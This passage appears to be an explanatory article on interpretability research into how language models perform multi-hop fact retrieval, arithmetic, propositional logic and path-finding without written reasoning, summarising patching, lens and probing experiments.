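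The model may also have a direct route from the description to the answer. The attribution graph for Dallas contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas. If such a shortcut is strong enough, the original answer remains the model's top prediction even after a perfect swap of the bridge entity. A weaker shortcut can exist on prompts where the swap succeeds, so the 70% may include questions that the model answers partly through a shortcut.

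Other failures might have little to do with how the model answered the original question. The researchers chose the new entities at random, and a swap can't produce the right number of legs for an animal if the model doesn't know how many that animal has. The model may also have finished the second hop before the layers where they made the swap.

Further tests could separate some of these cases. Asking a one-hop question about the new entity would show whether the model can retrieve the required fact. If a swap with the template lens or the independently built representation works where the J-lens swap failed, the model uses the bridge entity, and the J-lens direction caused the failure. A shortcut is the more likely explanation if the model can retrieve the fact, every swap fails, and the lens shows the new entity in the middle layers while the model still ranks the old answer first.

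## Whether the steps run in order, and why they fail to connect

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Layer-Order Inversion* that the hop-aligned circuits hypothesis fails for longer chains. The hypothesis is that the first hop of a question happens in earlier layers than the second, which seems natural because the second hop depends on the result of the first.

If the hypothesis is right, the bridge entity should become readable at an earlier layer than the answer, and in a four-hop chain each entity should become readable later than the last. Changing the bridge should affect the answer only until the model has finished the second lookup. The J-lens swaps on Claude Sonnet 4.5 fit the hypothesis, since swapping the bridge started to work at an earlier depth than swapping the answer. The hypothesis may also explain why a model that stores both facts can still answer wrongly: it may find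 the bridge only after it has passed the layers that store the second fact.

### The order on two-hop questions

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) built 82,020 two-hop questions from the database Wikidata for *Hopping Too Late*. One is "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", with John Lennon as the bridge entity and Yoko Ono as the answer. To remove questions that a model can answer without two hops, they also tried the shortened prompts "The spouse of the performer is" and "The spouse of Imagine is", and dropped the question if the model answered "Yoko Ono" to either.

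They then used Patchscopes to find the earliest layer at which each entity was readable, both at the last token of the song title and at the last token of the prompt. The table shows the average layers for questions the models answered correctly.

| Model (number of layers) | Bridge at the title | Bridge at the last token | Answer at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (32) | 8.9 | 15.3 | 16.2 |
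| Llama 2 13B (40) | 7.7 | 18.2 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B (32) | 8.9 | 14.3 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3 70B (80) | 27.1 | 35.2 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 5.4 | 11.4 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 5.0 | 12.2 | 13.5 |

In all six models, the bridge appears at the title before the answer appears at the last token. The order at the last token is less clear, and in three models the answer is readable there before the bridge. This doesn't contradict the hypothesis, because the last token could receive what it needs from the title without "John Lennon" becoming readable at that token. The averages also cover different sets of questions. For Llama 3 8B, Patchscopes found the bridge at the title in 46% of cases and the answer at the last token in 74%.

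### Four-hop questions

Liu and colleagues studied longer chains with MQuAKE, a set of questions with two to four hops. A four-hop question might ask for the continent of the country of citizenship of the spouse of the author of *Misery*. The chain runs from Stephen King to Tabitha King, then to the United States, then to North America. The team tested GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B on questions for which the model got both the whole chain and each fact right.

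They compared the first bridge entity, read at the last token of the subject (here, *Misery*), with the final answer, read at the last token of the question. These are the average earliest layers:

| Model | Hops | First bridge at the subject | Final answer at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 2 | 4.35 | 8.38 |
| | 3 | 3.60 | 5.05 |
| | 4 | 5.37 | 9.47 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 4.61 | 10.11 |
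| | 3 | 4.08 | 4.64 |
| | 4 | 5.61 | 4.24 |

On four-hop questions in Llama 3, the answer becomes readable more than a layer before the first bridge, which Liu and colleagues call layer-order inversion. This is the only inversion in the table. GPT-J keeps the expected order throughout, though it answered only 42 four-hop questions correctly.

Averages can hide what happens on individual questions, so the team also counted inversions question by question in Llama 3, using the questions for which both entities were readable. The answer came strictly first on 37% of two-hop, 46% of three-hop and 70% of four-hop questions. Inversion was more common on longer chains, but it also occurred on two-hop questions, where the averages show no sign of it.

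### What an early reading can mean

The earliest readable layer is a fragile measure because a single lucky reading is enough to set it. Suppose that text generated from a meaningless early activation names the right continent 2% of the time. With three attempts at each of the first five layers, the chance of at least one accidental match is

$$1 - 0.98^{15} \approx 26\%$$

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that readings from shallow layers can contain the names of common countries or cities by coincidence, so they repeated the analysis without the 90% of readings least similar to the question. The inversion on four-hop questions in Llama 3 shrank from 1.37 layers to 0.17 when they applied this cutoff to the whole dataset at once, and to 0.78 when they applied it to each question separately. The direction stayed the same, but much of the gap seems to depend on readings that may be noise.

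If the answer is really present at the last token by layer 4, it can't depend on a bridge that forms at the subject in layer 5 or 6. But the bridge may have been there earlier in a form that Patchscopes can't decode, or it may have formed at one of the tokens in between.

Third, the early answer may be real but come from a shortcut. A model could guess "North America" from the word "continent" and an English book title, without working out who wrote the book. Liu and colleagues required the model to know every fact in the chain, but it could still guess. Their selection included no test like Biran's, which removed part of the question. The model could also make such a guess while an ordered chain runs through later layers and settles the answer, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku had both a route through Texas and a direct one from Dallas to Austin.

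### Broad recall and later selection

Liu and colleagues propose that early layers recall many facts related to the question at once, including facts from later hops, and that attention in deeper layers selects the relevant ones. On this account, a model reaches its answer by a mixture of routes. Without the minor routes and in simpler notation, their formula for the probability of the right answer to a question with $n$ hops is

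$$P(\text{right answer}) \approx w_{\text{hops}}\; p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n + w_{\text{direct}}\; q$$

Here $w_{\text{hops}}$ is the chance that the model works through the hops, $w_{\text{direct}}$ is the chance that it recalls the answer directly, $p_i$ is the chance that it gets hop $i$ right, and $q$ is the chance that direct recall gives the right answer. The first term shrinks as the chain gets longer because it multiplies the chances of getting each hop right, but the second term may not shrink.

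Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model takes the hop-by-hop route 70% of the time and gets each hop right with probability 0.7. Otherwise it recalls the answer directly, which works 40% of the time. On two-hop questions, the model answers correctly by the hop-by-hop route 34% of the time and by direct recall 12% of the time, so direct recall produces 26% of the correct answers. On four-hop questions, those rates are 17% and 12%, so direct recall produces 42%. An analysis restricted to correct answers will therefore show more direct recall in longer chains, even if the model uses each route equally often at both lengths. This would explain why inversions become more common without models using the ordered route less often.

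To test whether the early readings matter, Liu and colleagues added random noise to the subject's embedding, saved the resulting activations, and copied them one at a time into a normal run. They measured how much each copy lowered the probability of the right answer. In GPT-J, damaging shallow activations at the last few tokens had a larger effect than damaging the subject, and the effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3, damaging activations at the last tokens had a much smaller effect than damaging the subject.

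This complicates the argument, because Llama 3 shows the inversion on average but depends little on the early states at the last tokens, while GPT-J depends on them but shows no inversion on average. The noise also disturbs everything that attention has brought over from the subject, so the drop in GPT-J doesn't show that the answer in particular mattered. A more specific test would replace "North America" with "Asia" at layer 4 of the last token and check whether the model's answer changes accordingly.

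Liu and colleagues have better support for the selection step. Damaging the output of deep attention layers at the last token clearly lowered the probability of the right answer, and more so in longer chains. Overall, their results count against the idea that every entity must become readable in turn, but they don't show that models answer typical two-hop questions without using the bridge entity.

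### When the bridge comes too late

Biran and colleagues also studied questions that models got wrong even though they answered each hop correctly on its own. They suspected that the model had identified John Lennon too deep in the network, where the remaining layers no longer stored the name of his wife. To test this, they gave the model a second chance to use its earlier layers, a method they call back-patching:

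1. The model processes the question, and the researchers save the residual stream at one position after a later layer, such as layer 15.
2. The model processes the same question again, and the researchers insert the saved vector at the same position in an earlier layer, such as layer 8.
3. The remaining layers run as usual.

Depending on the model and the position, this produced the right answer for 32% to 66% of the failed questions. But Biran and colleagues counted a question as fixed if any combination of layers worked, and a 32-layer model allows 496 combinations. If each had a 0.1% chance of producing the right answer by accident, independently of the others, at least one would succeed for 39% of questions. The combinations are far from independent, so luck probably explains less than this. The successes also cluster in particular layers, which luck alone wouldn't produce. Still, a comparison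 with unrelated vectors would show how much of the success rate depends on what the saved vector contains.

The evidence that the bridge comes too late on failed questions is mixed. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge first appeared at layer 11.9 on failed questions and at layer 8.9 on successful ones. But in Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, it appeared slightly earlier on failed questions.

Liu and colleagues instead think back-patching works because the inserted vector makes it easier for shallow layers to recall facts from later hops. On questions that their models got wrong despite having learned each fact, entities from later hops were less often readable, especially at the last token. Back-patching should help under either explanation, so its success doesn't show which is right.

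*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) tests more directly whether a bridge can arrive too late. The experiment asks about a country using a description, such as "the country of citizenship of" a person, instead of its name. It then replaces the activation at the end of the description with the model's own representation of the right country, taken from the sentence "This is about" followed by the country's name. Doing this in early to middle layers (2 to 10 in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5) raised accuracy from 3–6% to 20–26%, depending on the model, compared with 22–34% when the question named the country. Doing it in late layers failed. So a model can't use a bridge that arrives very late, although this doesn't establish how often lateness causes ordinary failures.

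Putting the facts in the right layers isn't always enough either. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, taught Llama 3 8B made-up facts by fine-tuning, or further training on new text. They trained only layers 0 to 12 on first-hop facts, such as whom a character married, and only layers 12 to 24 on second-hop facts, such as where the spouse was born. The model still could not combine the facts without writing out its reasoning. They also reasoned that depth alone could not explain accuracy far below 50%, because if models stored facts at random depths, about half of all pairs would be in the right order by chance.

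### Facts that only the lower layers can look up

Researchers can study such failures more closely in small models they train from scratch, because they know every fact the models have seen. In 2024, Wang and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial facts and found that the ability to combine two facts emerged through grokking, in which a model generalises only long after it has memorised its training data. The ability did not extend to facts the model had never had to combine in training.

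Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, investigated the reason. They trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 facts connecting 2,000 invented entities. The model saw every fact on its own. It also saw 273,600 two-hop questions with their answers, but the researchers kept 5% of the facts out of these questions. They then tested the model on new questions:

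| First fact | Second fact | Result |
|---|---|---|
| used in training questions | used in training questions | perfect accuracy after long training |
| seen only on its own | used in training questions | clear improvement, but later |
| used in training questions | seen only on its own | close to chance |
| seen only on its own | seen only on its own | close to chance |

The result depends on the second fact. Zhang and colleagues trace this to a division of labour between the layers. For example, when the model learns "John Lennon's spouse is Yoko Ono" as a single fact, the lower layers look up Ono, and the upper layers only have to turn her representation into the output. In a two-hop question, the lower layers find Lennon instead, and his representation is ready at around layer 5. The upper layers must then look up his spouse, but they have learned to do this only for facts that served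 as the second hop in training.

This is a more specific version of the idea that the bridge comes too late. The model stores the fact, but only in layers that the computation has already passed. As evidence, Zhang and colleagues show that a linear map from layer 5 predicts the final activation almost perfectly for single facts, but clearly less well for two-hop questions. This is consistent with the upper layers only converting a finished result for single facts, while still computing the answer for two-hop questions.

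In a stronger test, the top four layers shared their weights with the bottom four, so the model ran the same layers twice. A fact that the layers could look up on the first pass was then also available on the second. Accuracy rose to 97% when only the second fact was missing from the training questions and to 84% when both were. On natural-language questions, the same design reached 79% and 66%, respectively. Looping is a kind of built-in back-patching, except that the model learns during training to use the returned vector.

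### One entity, several representations

Running the layers twice helps only if they can use their own output as input. "The performer of Imagine" and "the husband of Yoko Ono" both describe John Lennon, but a model could represent him differently in each case. A lookup that works for one representation might then fail for the other.

Zhang and colleagues tested for this by patching, replacing the bridge's activation at layer 5 during a two-hop question with one for the same entity from a different fact. Early in training, the model usually stopped giving the right answer after the replacement, so its representations still depended on the context. Later in training, it still answered correctly. Activations from facts used in the training questions became interchangeable first, at about the time the model began to answer new questions built from such facts. Activations from the other facts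 became interchangeable later, as accuracy improved on questions that had one of those facts as the first hop.

Random noise in the same place made the model fail, so the model does use this activation. The researchers also replaced the activation at the token for the second relation with one from a question that had a different answer, in case the original answer was already present there.

The close match between patching and accuracy is to be expected, because the two tests are nearly the same. Suppose a training question asks for the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", and researchers insert the Lennon activation from "the writer of Jealous Guy". The upper layers then perform almost the same computation as if the question had asked for the spouse of the writer of "Jealous Guy". Patching locates the information that the second hop uses, but its rising together with accuracy is not independent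 evidence that aligned representations cause generalisation.

Shi offers better causal evidence from ordinary language models. The preprint examines models fine-tuned on a new fact, such as that a person is now a citizen of Japan. The models can state the new fact, but when asked for the head of state of that person's country, they often name the old country's head of state or answer "Japan". Balesni and colleagues had speculated that a bridge entity has to serve as both the output of one lookup and the input of the next, and that a representation learned for one role may not suit the other.

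Shi's measurements agree with this. In Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuning did not move the activation closer to the new entity at the layer where the second hop finishes reading the bridge. When Shi replaced this activation with the model's own representation of the new entity, accuracy rose from 21–28% to about 55% in Qwen2.5 and to 35–51% in two other models. Inserting the representation of the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20% accuracy.

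The preprint then adds a term to the training loss that teaches the model to represent the bridge in this form:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{read}} = \frac{\lVert h_t(d(s)) - e_t(o) \rVert^2}{\lVert e_t(o) \rVert^2}$$

Here $h_t(d(s))$ is the layer-$t$ activation at the end of a description such as "the country of citizenship of" the person, and $e_t(o)$ is the original model's activation when it reads the name of the new country. Another term keeps other people's countries unchanged. After this training, Qwen2.5 answered 71% of the two-hop questions correctly, compared with 30% after ordinary fine-tuning. Its accuracy on the same chains with their original facts was 54%. Putting the old entity back into these models lowered accuracy sharply again.

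Even an ideal bridge doesn't prevent every failure. When Shi inserted the new entity's representation into Qwen2.5 before any fine-tuning, the model gave the new entity's answer on only 68% of the questions. Without intervention, it correctly answered 51% of questions of the same form about its original facts. The gap suggests that an imprecise bridge may also cause some failures with facts from the original training, although the two figures concern different entities.

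### Ruling out shortcuts

A correct answer to a real-world question may involve no second hop. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" may have appeared together so often in the training documents that a model gives the right answer without identifying the year. They therefore exclude questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training. This is stricter than deleting part of the question, because only the whole question may trigger an association. But nobody can search the full training data of most models, so some shortcuts may remain. Balesni and colleagues conclude from this work that memorisation explains much but not all of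 the success on real-world questions.

One experiment tested two-step inference with fictional facts. For example, a model learned that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing, and then had to say where Russ's spouse was born. The training data included the two-hop answers for 450 such chains, so that the model could learn to combine facts, but only the separate facts for another 243. On these 243, Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o all did no better than chance when they answered without written reasoning, although they had learned the individual facts.

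The models did better when both facts appeared in the same training document. That could reflect a shortcut, since the model also learns from such a document to connect Russ with Showing directly. They also did better when the prompt contained both facts, because the model then doesn't have to retrieve either from its weights.

The clearest success combined a fictional fact with a real one. After learning that an invented person's favourite programming language is Scala, Llama 3 8B could sometimes name the creator of that person's favourite language. Across 17 sets of facts, it correctly answered about 20% of the two-hop questions. It could recall nearly all of the fictional facts and about 65% of the real ones, so it failed to connect most of the pairs it could recall. But the person and the answer can't have appeared together in its training data, so its successes are strong evidence that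 it took both steps without writing them out.

Balesni and colleagues were surprised that a real second fact made such a difference. Results from the small models suggest a possible explanation. The fictional birthplaces had appeared only on their own, like the second facts on which Zhang's models failed. Facts about Scala appear in many contexts in ordinary text, and the upper layers may have learned to look them up from some of those contexts.

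### How often models succeed

The MQuAKE results show roughly how success depends on the length of the chain. The table includes only questions for which the model knew every individual fact. The percentages are calculated from the counts Liu and colleagues report.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 44% (233 of 531) | 27% (133 of 499) | 19% (42 of 220) |
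| Llama 3 8B | 59% (609 of 1,029) | 41% (330 of 807) | 41% (275 of 672) |

Llama 3 answers questions with longer chains correctly more often than a simple model of failure predicts. If it had an independent 59% chance of connecting each pair of neighbouring facts, it would correctly answer 35% of three-hop and 21% of four-hop questions. Shortcuts that skip part of the chain may explain the difference, and the four-hop questions may also happen to contain easier facts.

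Models with 8 billion parameters can fail at even a very simple chain. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which the prompt gives three people's birth years and pairs each of them with another person born in the same year. The model has to give the birth year of one of these other people. Guessing among the three years scores 33.3%, and no model of this size trained on a trillion tokens reliably did better. Llama 3 8B, which is about as large but was trained on far more text, answered some of Balesni's questions when both facts were in the prompt. The amount of training may therefore matter as much as the number of layers.

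Larger models do better on some two-hop questions. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) asked models for letters in names they first had to retrieve, such as the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek V3 got 61% right and Kimi K2 got 69%. A model is unlikely to have learned a direct association between Haryana and the answer, "h", although common final letters are easy to guess. These questions also need only one fact about the world, because the second hop is about spelling.

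Three-hop questions were much harder for a stronger model. Brauer and colleagues cite measurements by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt showing that Gemini 3 Pro answered 18% of three-hop questions correctly. Its accuracy rose to 34% with 300 counting numbers between the question and the answer. Such filler also raised accuracy on the letter questions to 70% for DeepSeek V3 and 75% for Kimi K2.

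Filler contains no information about the question, but it gives the model more positions to work in parallel. Brauer and colleagues examined this with questions that ask for the sum of two retrieved numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. In DeepSeek V3, the logit lens showed the first number at early filler positions and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer, but only when the model answered correctly. Both numbers were still readable when it answered wrongly.

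## Arithmetic, propositional logic and path-finding

Claude Opus 4.5 completes "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49 without writing out any steps. It has to work out 21 and then 42 first. Such a chain is in some ways easier to study than a chain of facts, because the model needs no knowledge of the world and a researcher can change each intermediate result by changing a number in the prompt.

### 21, then 42, then 49

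In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens at the last token of this prompt and recorded how highly it ranked the three numbers at each layer. None appears in the first third of the network. All three then climb the ranking together until about 71% of the network's depth, where 21 reaches first place. First place passes to 42 about eight percentage points deeper, and to 49 only in the final layers.

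It is odd that the numbers climb together, because the model needs 42 before it can compute 49. It may at first represent the numbers only roughly, which would raise many of them at once. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, the J-lens vectors that stood for 21 included near misses such as "twent", 26 and 29. The layer where a number reaches the top is therefore better evidence than the layer where it first becomes readable, which was the measure that caused problems on four-hop questions. Among the 25 layers the team studied, 21 and 42 reach the top only two layers apart.

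Similar traces appear when the model calculates while writing about something else. The team told Sonnet 4.5 to evaluate 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the J-lens showed "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven", and in the final layers, the rest of the word.

### A check without the J-lens

An appendix tests whether the model uses each number at these depths, with vectors that the team built without the J-lens. To replace 21 with another value $v$, they averaged the activations over many prompts whose first sum is $v$ and subtracted the average over prompts whose first sum is 21. They then added the difference to the residual stream at a single layer $L$:

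$$h'_L = h_L + \left(\mu_L(v) - \mu_L(21)\right)$$

The patch succeeds if the answer that $v$ implies gets a higher logit than 49. The team repeated this for many values of $v$ at every layer, and used the same method for 42 and 49. The table shows where each patch worked, with one example of a new value:

| Replaced value | New value | Implied answer | Depth at which the patch works |
|---|---|---|---|
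| 21 | 25 | 25 × 2 + 7 = 57 | around 71% |
| 42 | 50 | 50 + 7 = 57 | around 79% |
| 49 | 57 | 57 | last few layers |

These are the depths at which the J-lens showed each number reaching the top. The patch for 21 has no effect at earlier or later layers. At earlier layers, the model probably hasn't added 4 and 17 yet, so prompts with different sums still have similar averages. At later layers, it has already used 21 to compute 42.

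The failure at later layers also suggests that the average for 25 didn't simply carry the final answer, 57, since the patch should then have worked best near the end of the network. The readout and the patching cover one short calculation in one model, so they don't show how often models work through a calculation in this order.

### Doubling in place of "times two"

The team also traced the calculation in Sonnet 4.5, using an attribution graph with J-lens vectors as its nodes. The J-lens gives each node a name without any dictionary training, but most of the influence on the answer flows through parts of the activations that the J-lens vectors don't cover. In simplified form, the graph looks like this:

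```
21 ────────┐
           ├→ 42 ───┐
"doubled" ─┘        ├→ 49
                    │
7 (unnamed) ────────┘
```

The number 2 never appears as a node. Sonnet seems to merge the multiplication sign and the 2 into one operation, doubling, before applying it to 21. The team tested this by swapping J-lens vectors at every token in the upper half of the network:

| Swap | Implied answer | Effect |
|---|---|---|
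| "doubled" → "tripled" | 21 × 3 + 7 = 70 | 70 comes first |
| 42 → 63 | 63 + 7 = 70 | 70 comes first |
| 21 → 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 = 133 | 133 comes first |
| 7 → another number | depends on the number | more likely, but 49 stays first |
| 4 or 17 → another number | depends on the number | almost none |

The number 63 leads to 70 when it replaces one result and to 133 when it replaces the other. Later layers must therefore do further arithmetic with it, and that arithmetic depends on which result it replaced.

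The first addition, 4 + 17 = 21, is harder to trace. The 21 node receives some input from "seventeen" but none from 4, and Gurnee and colleagues conclude that this addition happens outside the J-space. But the swaps covered only the upper half of the network, so Sonnet may also have read the 4 and the 17 at earlier layers.

These results may help explain why swaps of number words failed in all 48 trials of an earlier experiment. Those numbers were in the prompt, like the 4 and the 17 here, while the model computed 21 and 42. The J-space may hold computed results more reliably than numbers the model has only read, although the two experiments also used different tasks.

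### How a model adds 4 and 17

Research on addition suggests that the step from 4 and 17 to 21 consists of several smaller ones. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues found two parallel paths for sums such as 36 + 59. One estimates the sum, and the other computes its last digit exactly. Together these determine the answer if the estimate is off by less than five, because numbers with the same last digit are at least ten apart. For 4 + 17, an estimate of 19 and a last digit of 1 would leave only 21.

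Gurnee and colleagues used the J-lens to examine features from that study. One feature is active when a sum ends in 95. Its input side responds to numbers that end in 5 and to numbers whose last two digits are close to 95, so it combines an exact digit with an estimate. Its output raises the scores of numbers ending in 95 and lowers those of competing numbers. Another feature works like an entry in a rough addition table. It is active when both numbers being added fall into certain ranges, mostly 25 to 40 above a multiple of 50, and it outputs an approximate sum modulo 50. It would treat 30 + 35 = 65 and 80 + 35 = 115 alike, since both sums leave a remainder of 15 when divided by 50.

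In 2024, Nikankin and colleagues described arithmetic in language models as a "bag of heuristics". Many neurons each apply a rule of thumb that is too crude to give the answer alone, and the right number wins because it satisfies the most rules. With three invented rules, the scores for 4 + 17 might look like this:

| Rule | 20 | 21 | 22 | 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The result is between 20 and 29 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
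| The result ends in 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The result is odd | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in work on open models, described how the numbers themselves are arranged in the activations. They found that a number's representation combines its size with its position on several circles, each of which repeats after a fixed interval, such as 10 or 100. On the circle with period 10, each unit corresponds to 36 degrees. The number 4 is at 144 degrees, and 17 is at 612 degrees, which is the same position as 252. Adding the angles gives 396 degrees, or 36 after a full turn, which is the position of every number that ends in 1. In terms of coordinates, the model would need to compute

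$$\cos(\alpha + \beta) = \cos\alpha \cos\beta - \sin\alpha \sin\beta$$

and a similar formula for the sine. The products require a nonlinear step, which an MLP could carry out.

These accounts can describe the same computation. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 1 applies a rule of thumb, and its activity also repeats with a period of 10. A neuron that responds to sums between 20 and 29 contributes to the estimate. The studies examined different models, though, and none examined Opus 4.5, so we don't know whether it adds this way.

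### Is "21" a single step?

For the rest of the calculation, 21 behaves like a single value. Replacing it with another number makes the next operation apply to that number, and the answer changes accordingly. This makes 21 a good variable in a causal model of the whole expression.

The model may still reach 21 in more than one operation. The J-lens has no token for "ends in 1" or "about 20", so it may miss these partial results and show only the finished number. The mean-difference patch can't reveal them either, because it replaces the number's size and last digit together.

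A finer experiment would change only one part. Replacing "ends in 1" with "ends in 3" should turn the sum into 23 and the final answer into 53. Zhu and colleagues (2025) reported that one digit of a number can be changed independently of the others in single additions, but nobody seems to have tried this within a chain like this one.

A model that combines an estimate with an exact last digit may never represent a carry. That could be one reason the interpretability benchmark MIB found no convincing carry variable in its models. The network may use different steps from the textbook method of addition, even though that method is a natural first hypothesis.

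### A problem with two rules

In a logic problem, the model has to find out which of the given statements matter before it can use them. *A Implies B* (2024), a study by researchers at Purdue University and Google, uses problems of this form:

- **Rules:** P or Q implies R. S implies T.
- **Facts:** P is true, Q is false, S is true.
- **Question:** Is R true?

The prompt also contains four or six solved examples, so the model answers with a short proof that begins "P is true". The researchers study the forward pass that produces the first token, "P". In this pass, the model has to find the rule about R, look up the facts about P and Q, and choose the variable that is true. It doesn't have to conclude that R is true until later, when part of the proof is already in the text.

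The first token is also the hardest part of the "or" problems. Whenever a model got one of these proofs wrong, the proof's first token was already wrong. Mistral-7B solved about 70% of the "or" problems correctly, and Gemma-2-9B about 83%. The larger Gemma-2-27B reached 86% on a mixture of "or" and "and" problems.

### Four kinds of attention heads

To find the components involved, the researchers changed only the question, from R to T, which changes the correct first token from "P" to "S". They patched activations from the changed prompt into a run on the original prompt and measured how far the logits moved from "P" towards "S".

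In Gemma-2-9B, a few attention heads had large effects. The MLPs had little effect, except for the one in the first layer, which seems mainly to help encode the tokens. In arithmetic, by contrast, MLP features and neurons do much of the computation. The logic problem already contains everything the model has to write, so its main task is to find the right statement and copy from it.

The researchers then patched the query, key and value of each head separately. If patching the query has a large effect, the head looks at a different place when the question changes. If only the value matters, the head looks at the same place but copies something different. They found four kinds of heads:

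| Role | Layers | Where the head looks | What matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locate the rule | 19–23 | from the "R" in the question to the "R" in the rule (over 85% of its attention) | query |
| Move the information | 20–24 | from the last token to the "R" in the question (about 50%) | value |
| Process the facts | 24–26 | from the last token to the relevant fact (about 60%) | query |
| Decide | 28–30 | from the last token to the "P" in "P is true" (about 80%) | query |

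The percentages are averages for one head of each kind. For the last three rows, they leave out attention to the solved examples.

The locating heads store information about the rule at the "R" in the question. The moving heads carry it to the last token, where the fact-processing heads use it to look for the relevant facts. The deciding heads then pick the variable the proof should start with. The layers of neighbouring groups overlap, so the steps don't have strict boundaries. For instance, one moving head is in layer 20, while some locating heads are in layers 21 to 23.

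### Testing the circuit

Attention weights show where a head attends, but they don't prove what it does there. To test the locating heads, the researchers reversed the order of the two rules, which doesn't change the answer, and patched only the keys at the rules from the reversed prompt into the normal run. A head that searches for "R" should then attend to the wrong place. As expected, patching the locating heads' keys had the largest effects. In Gemma-2-9B, two heads share each set of keys, so this experiment can't distinguish between the heads in a pair. In another test, the researchers swapped the truth values of the facts, and the fact-processing heads had the largest effects.

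They then tested whether the 13 heads in the circuit are sufficient. From the question onward, these heads worked as usual, while all other heads had the activations they would have had if the question had been about T. The table shows the lead of "P" over "S" as a share of its normal lead:

| Heads that work as usual | Lead of the right answer |
|---|---|
| None | −1.00 |
| All 13 | 0.94 |
| All except the locating heads | −0.97 |
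| All except the moving heads | −0.40 |
| All except the fact-processing heads | 0.17 |
| All except the deciding heads | −1.11 |

A value of −1 means the model prefers "S" as strongly as it normally prefers "P". With all 13 heads, the model recovers 94% of its normal preference for "P". Leaving out any one of the four groups makes it prefer the wrong answer or only slightly prefer the right one, so each group is also necessary.

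The 94% result shows that the 13 heads are nearly sufficient for the part of the computation that depends on the question. It doesn't show that they solve the whole problem on their own. The MLPs still run, and the other heads receive activations from a prompt with the same rules and facts, so anything the model works out from these regardless of the question is still available. The test is also weaker evidence of how the model chooses between P and Q, because the score compares "P" with a variable from the other rule.

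### How far the circuit carries over

The researchers found the same four kinds of heads in Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-27B. All three models also seem to do little with the rules and facts until they have processed the question, a pattern the researchers call lazy reasoning. When Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B later write the rule into the proof, they reuse their locating and deciding heads.

The circuit in Gemma-2-27B is less sequential, because some of its fact-processing heads influence the output directly, without going through the deciding heads. It also has heads that attend to "and" and "or" in the rules, which matter when the researchers change one word into the other. If P is true and Q is false, the proof should start with "P" for the rule "P or Q implies R" and with "Q" for "P and Q implies R".

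The researchers report that such heads seem to be absent or unimportant in Gemma-2-9B. But they studied the two smaller models only on "or" problems, where a model doesn't need to distinguish the two words, so the difference may come from the task as much as from the model's size. Their analysis of the 27-billion-parameter model is also partial, because the experiments require a lot of computing power. They did not test longer chains, so we don't know whether a model would reuse the same heads for a third rule or need new ones in later layers.

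### Small transformers trained on one task

For comparison, the researchers trained three-layer transformers on the same kind of logic problem. These models solved almost all the problems, but their components had less distinct roles. They also delayed less of the computation, since a linear probe could already read part of the answer after the second layer.

Their depth may explain some of this. In Gemma-2-9B, four attention steps happen in sequence, each depending on the last. A three-layer transformer has too few layers for this sequence, so it has to merge some steps or prepare them earlier. Specialised training could have the same effect, because a model that sees only one type of problem can learn which facts it is likely to need. The models differ in both depth and training, so comparing them can't separate the two explanations.

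A small model doesn't have to mix its steps together, however. In 2024, Brinkmann and colleagues trained a small transformer to find paths in trees. The input lists the connections in random order and gives a start and a goal, and the model has to write out the path. Take this tree, with the start at 1 and the goal at 5:

```
        1
      /   \
     2     3
    / \   / \
   4   5 6   7
```

A model that works forwards has to choose between 2 and 3 before it has identified which branch contains the goal. Working backwards involves no choice, because every point below the top has exactly one connection leading to it. The goal, 5, is reached from 2, and 2 is reached from 1, so the first move is to 2.

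The trained transformer searches backwards, towards the start of the path. For each connection, an early layer combines the two ends at one token position. Later layers use attention to find the connection that leads to the current point and copy the point it comes from, which moves the search one level closer to the start. The number of layers limits how far this search can go. For longer paths, the model also traces other stretches in parallel, stores them at different token positions and combines them, so its layers don't always follow the path from one end to the other.

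The logic circuit in Gemma-2-9B also starts from what is being asked and then locates the rule and the fact needed to answer it. But Brinkmann's transformer was trained only on trees, while the Gemma models' heads developed through training on general text.

### Before or during the written reasoning

A model that writes out its steps could still have worked out the answer while reading the problem. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues tested this in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (2026), using short equations such as "A = 3 + B, B = 4 + 1; A = ?". They gave the model three solved examples to show it how to write the steps, which for this problem include the sub-answer B = 5 and the final answer A = 8.

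The team examined nine open models with 3 to 34 billion parameters. For each variable, token position and layer, they trained a separate linear probe on 10,000 problems and tested it on 2,000 others. No calculation appeared in both sets. They counted a value as present once a probe could read it with more than 90% accuracy.

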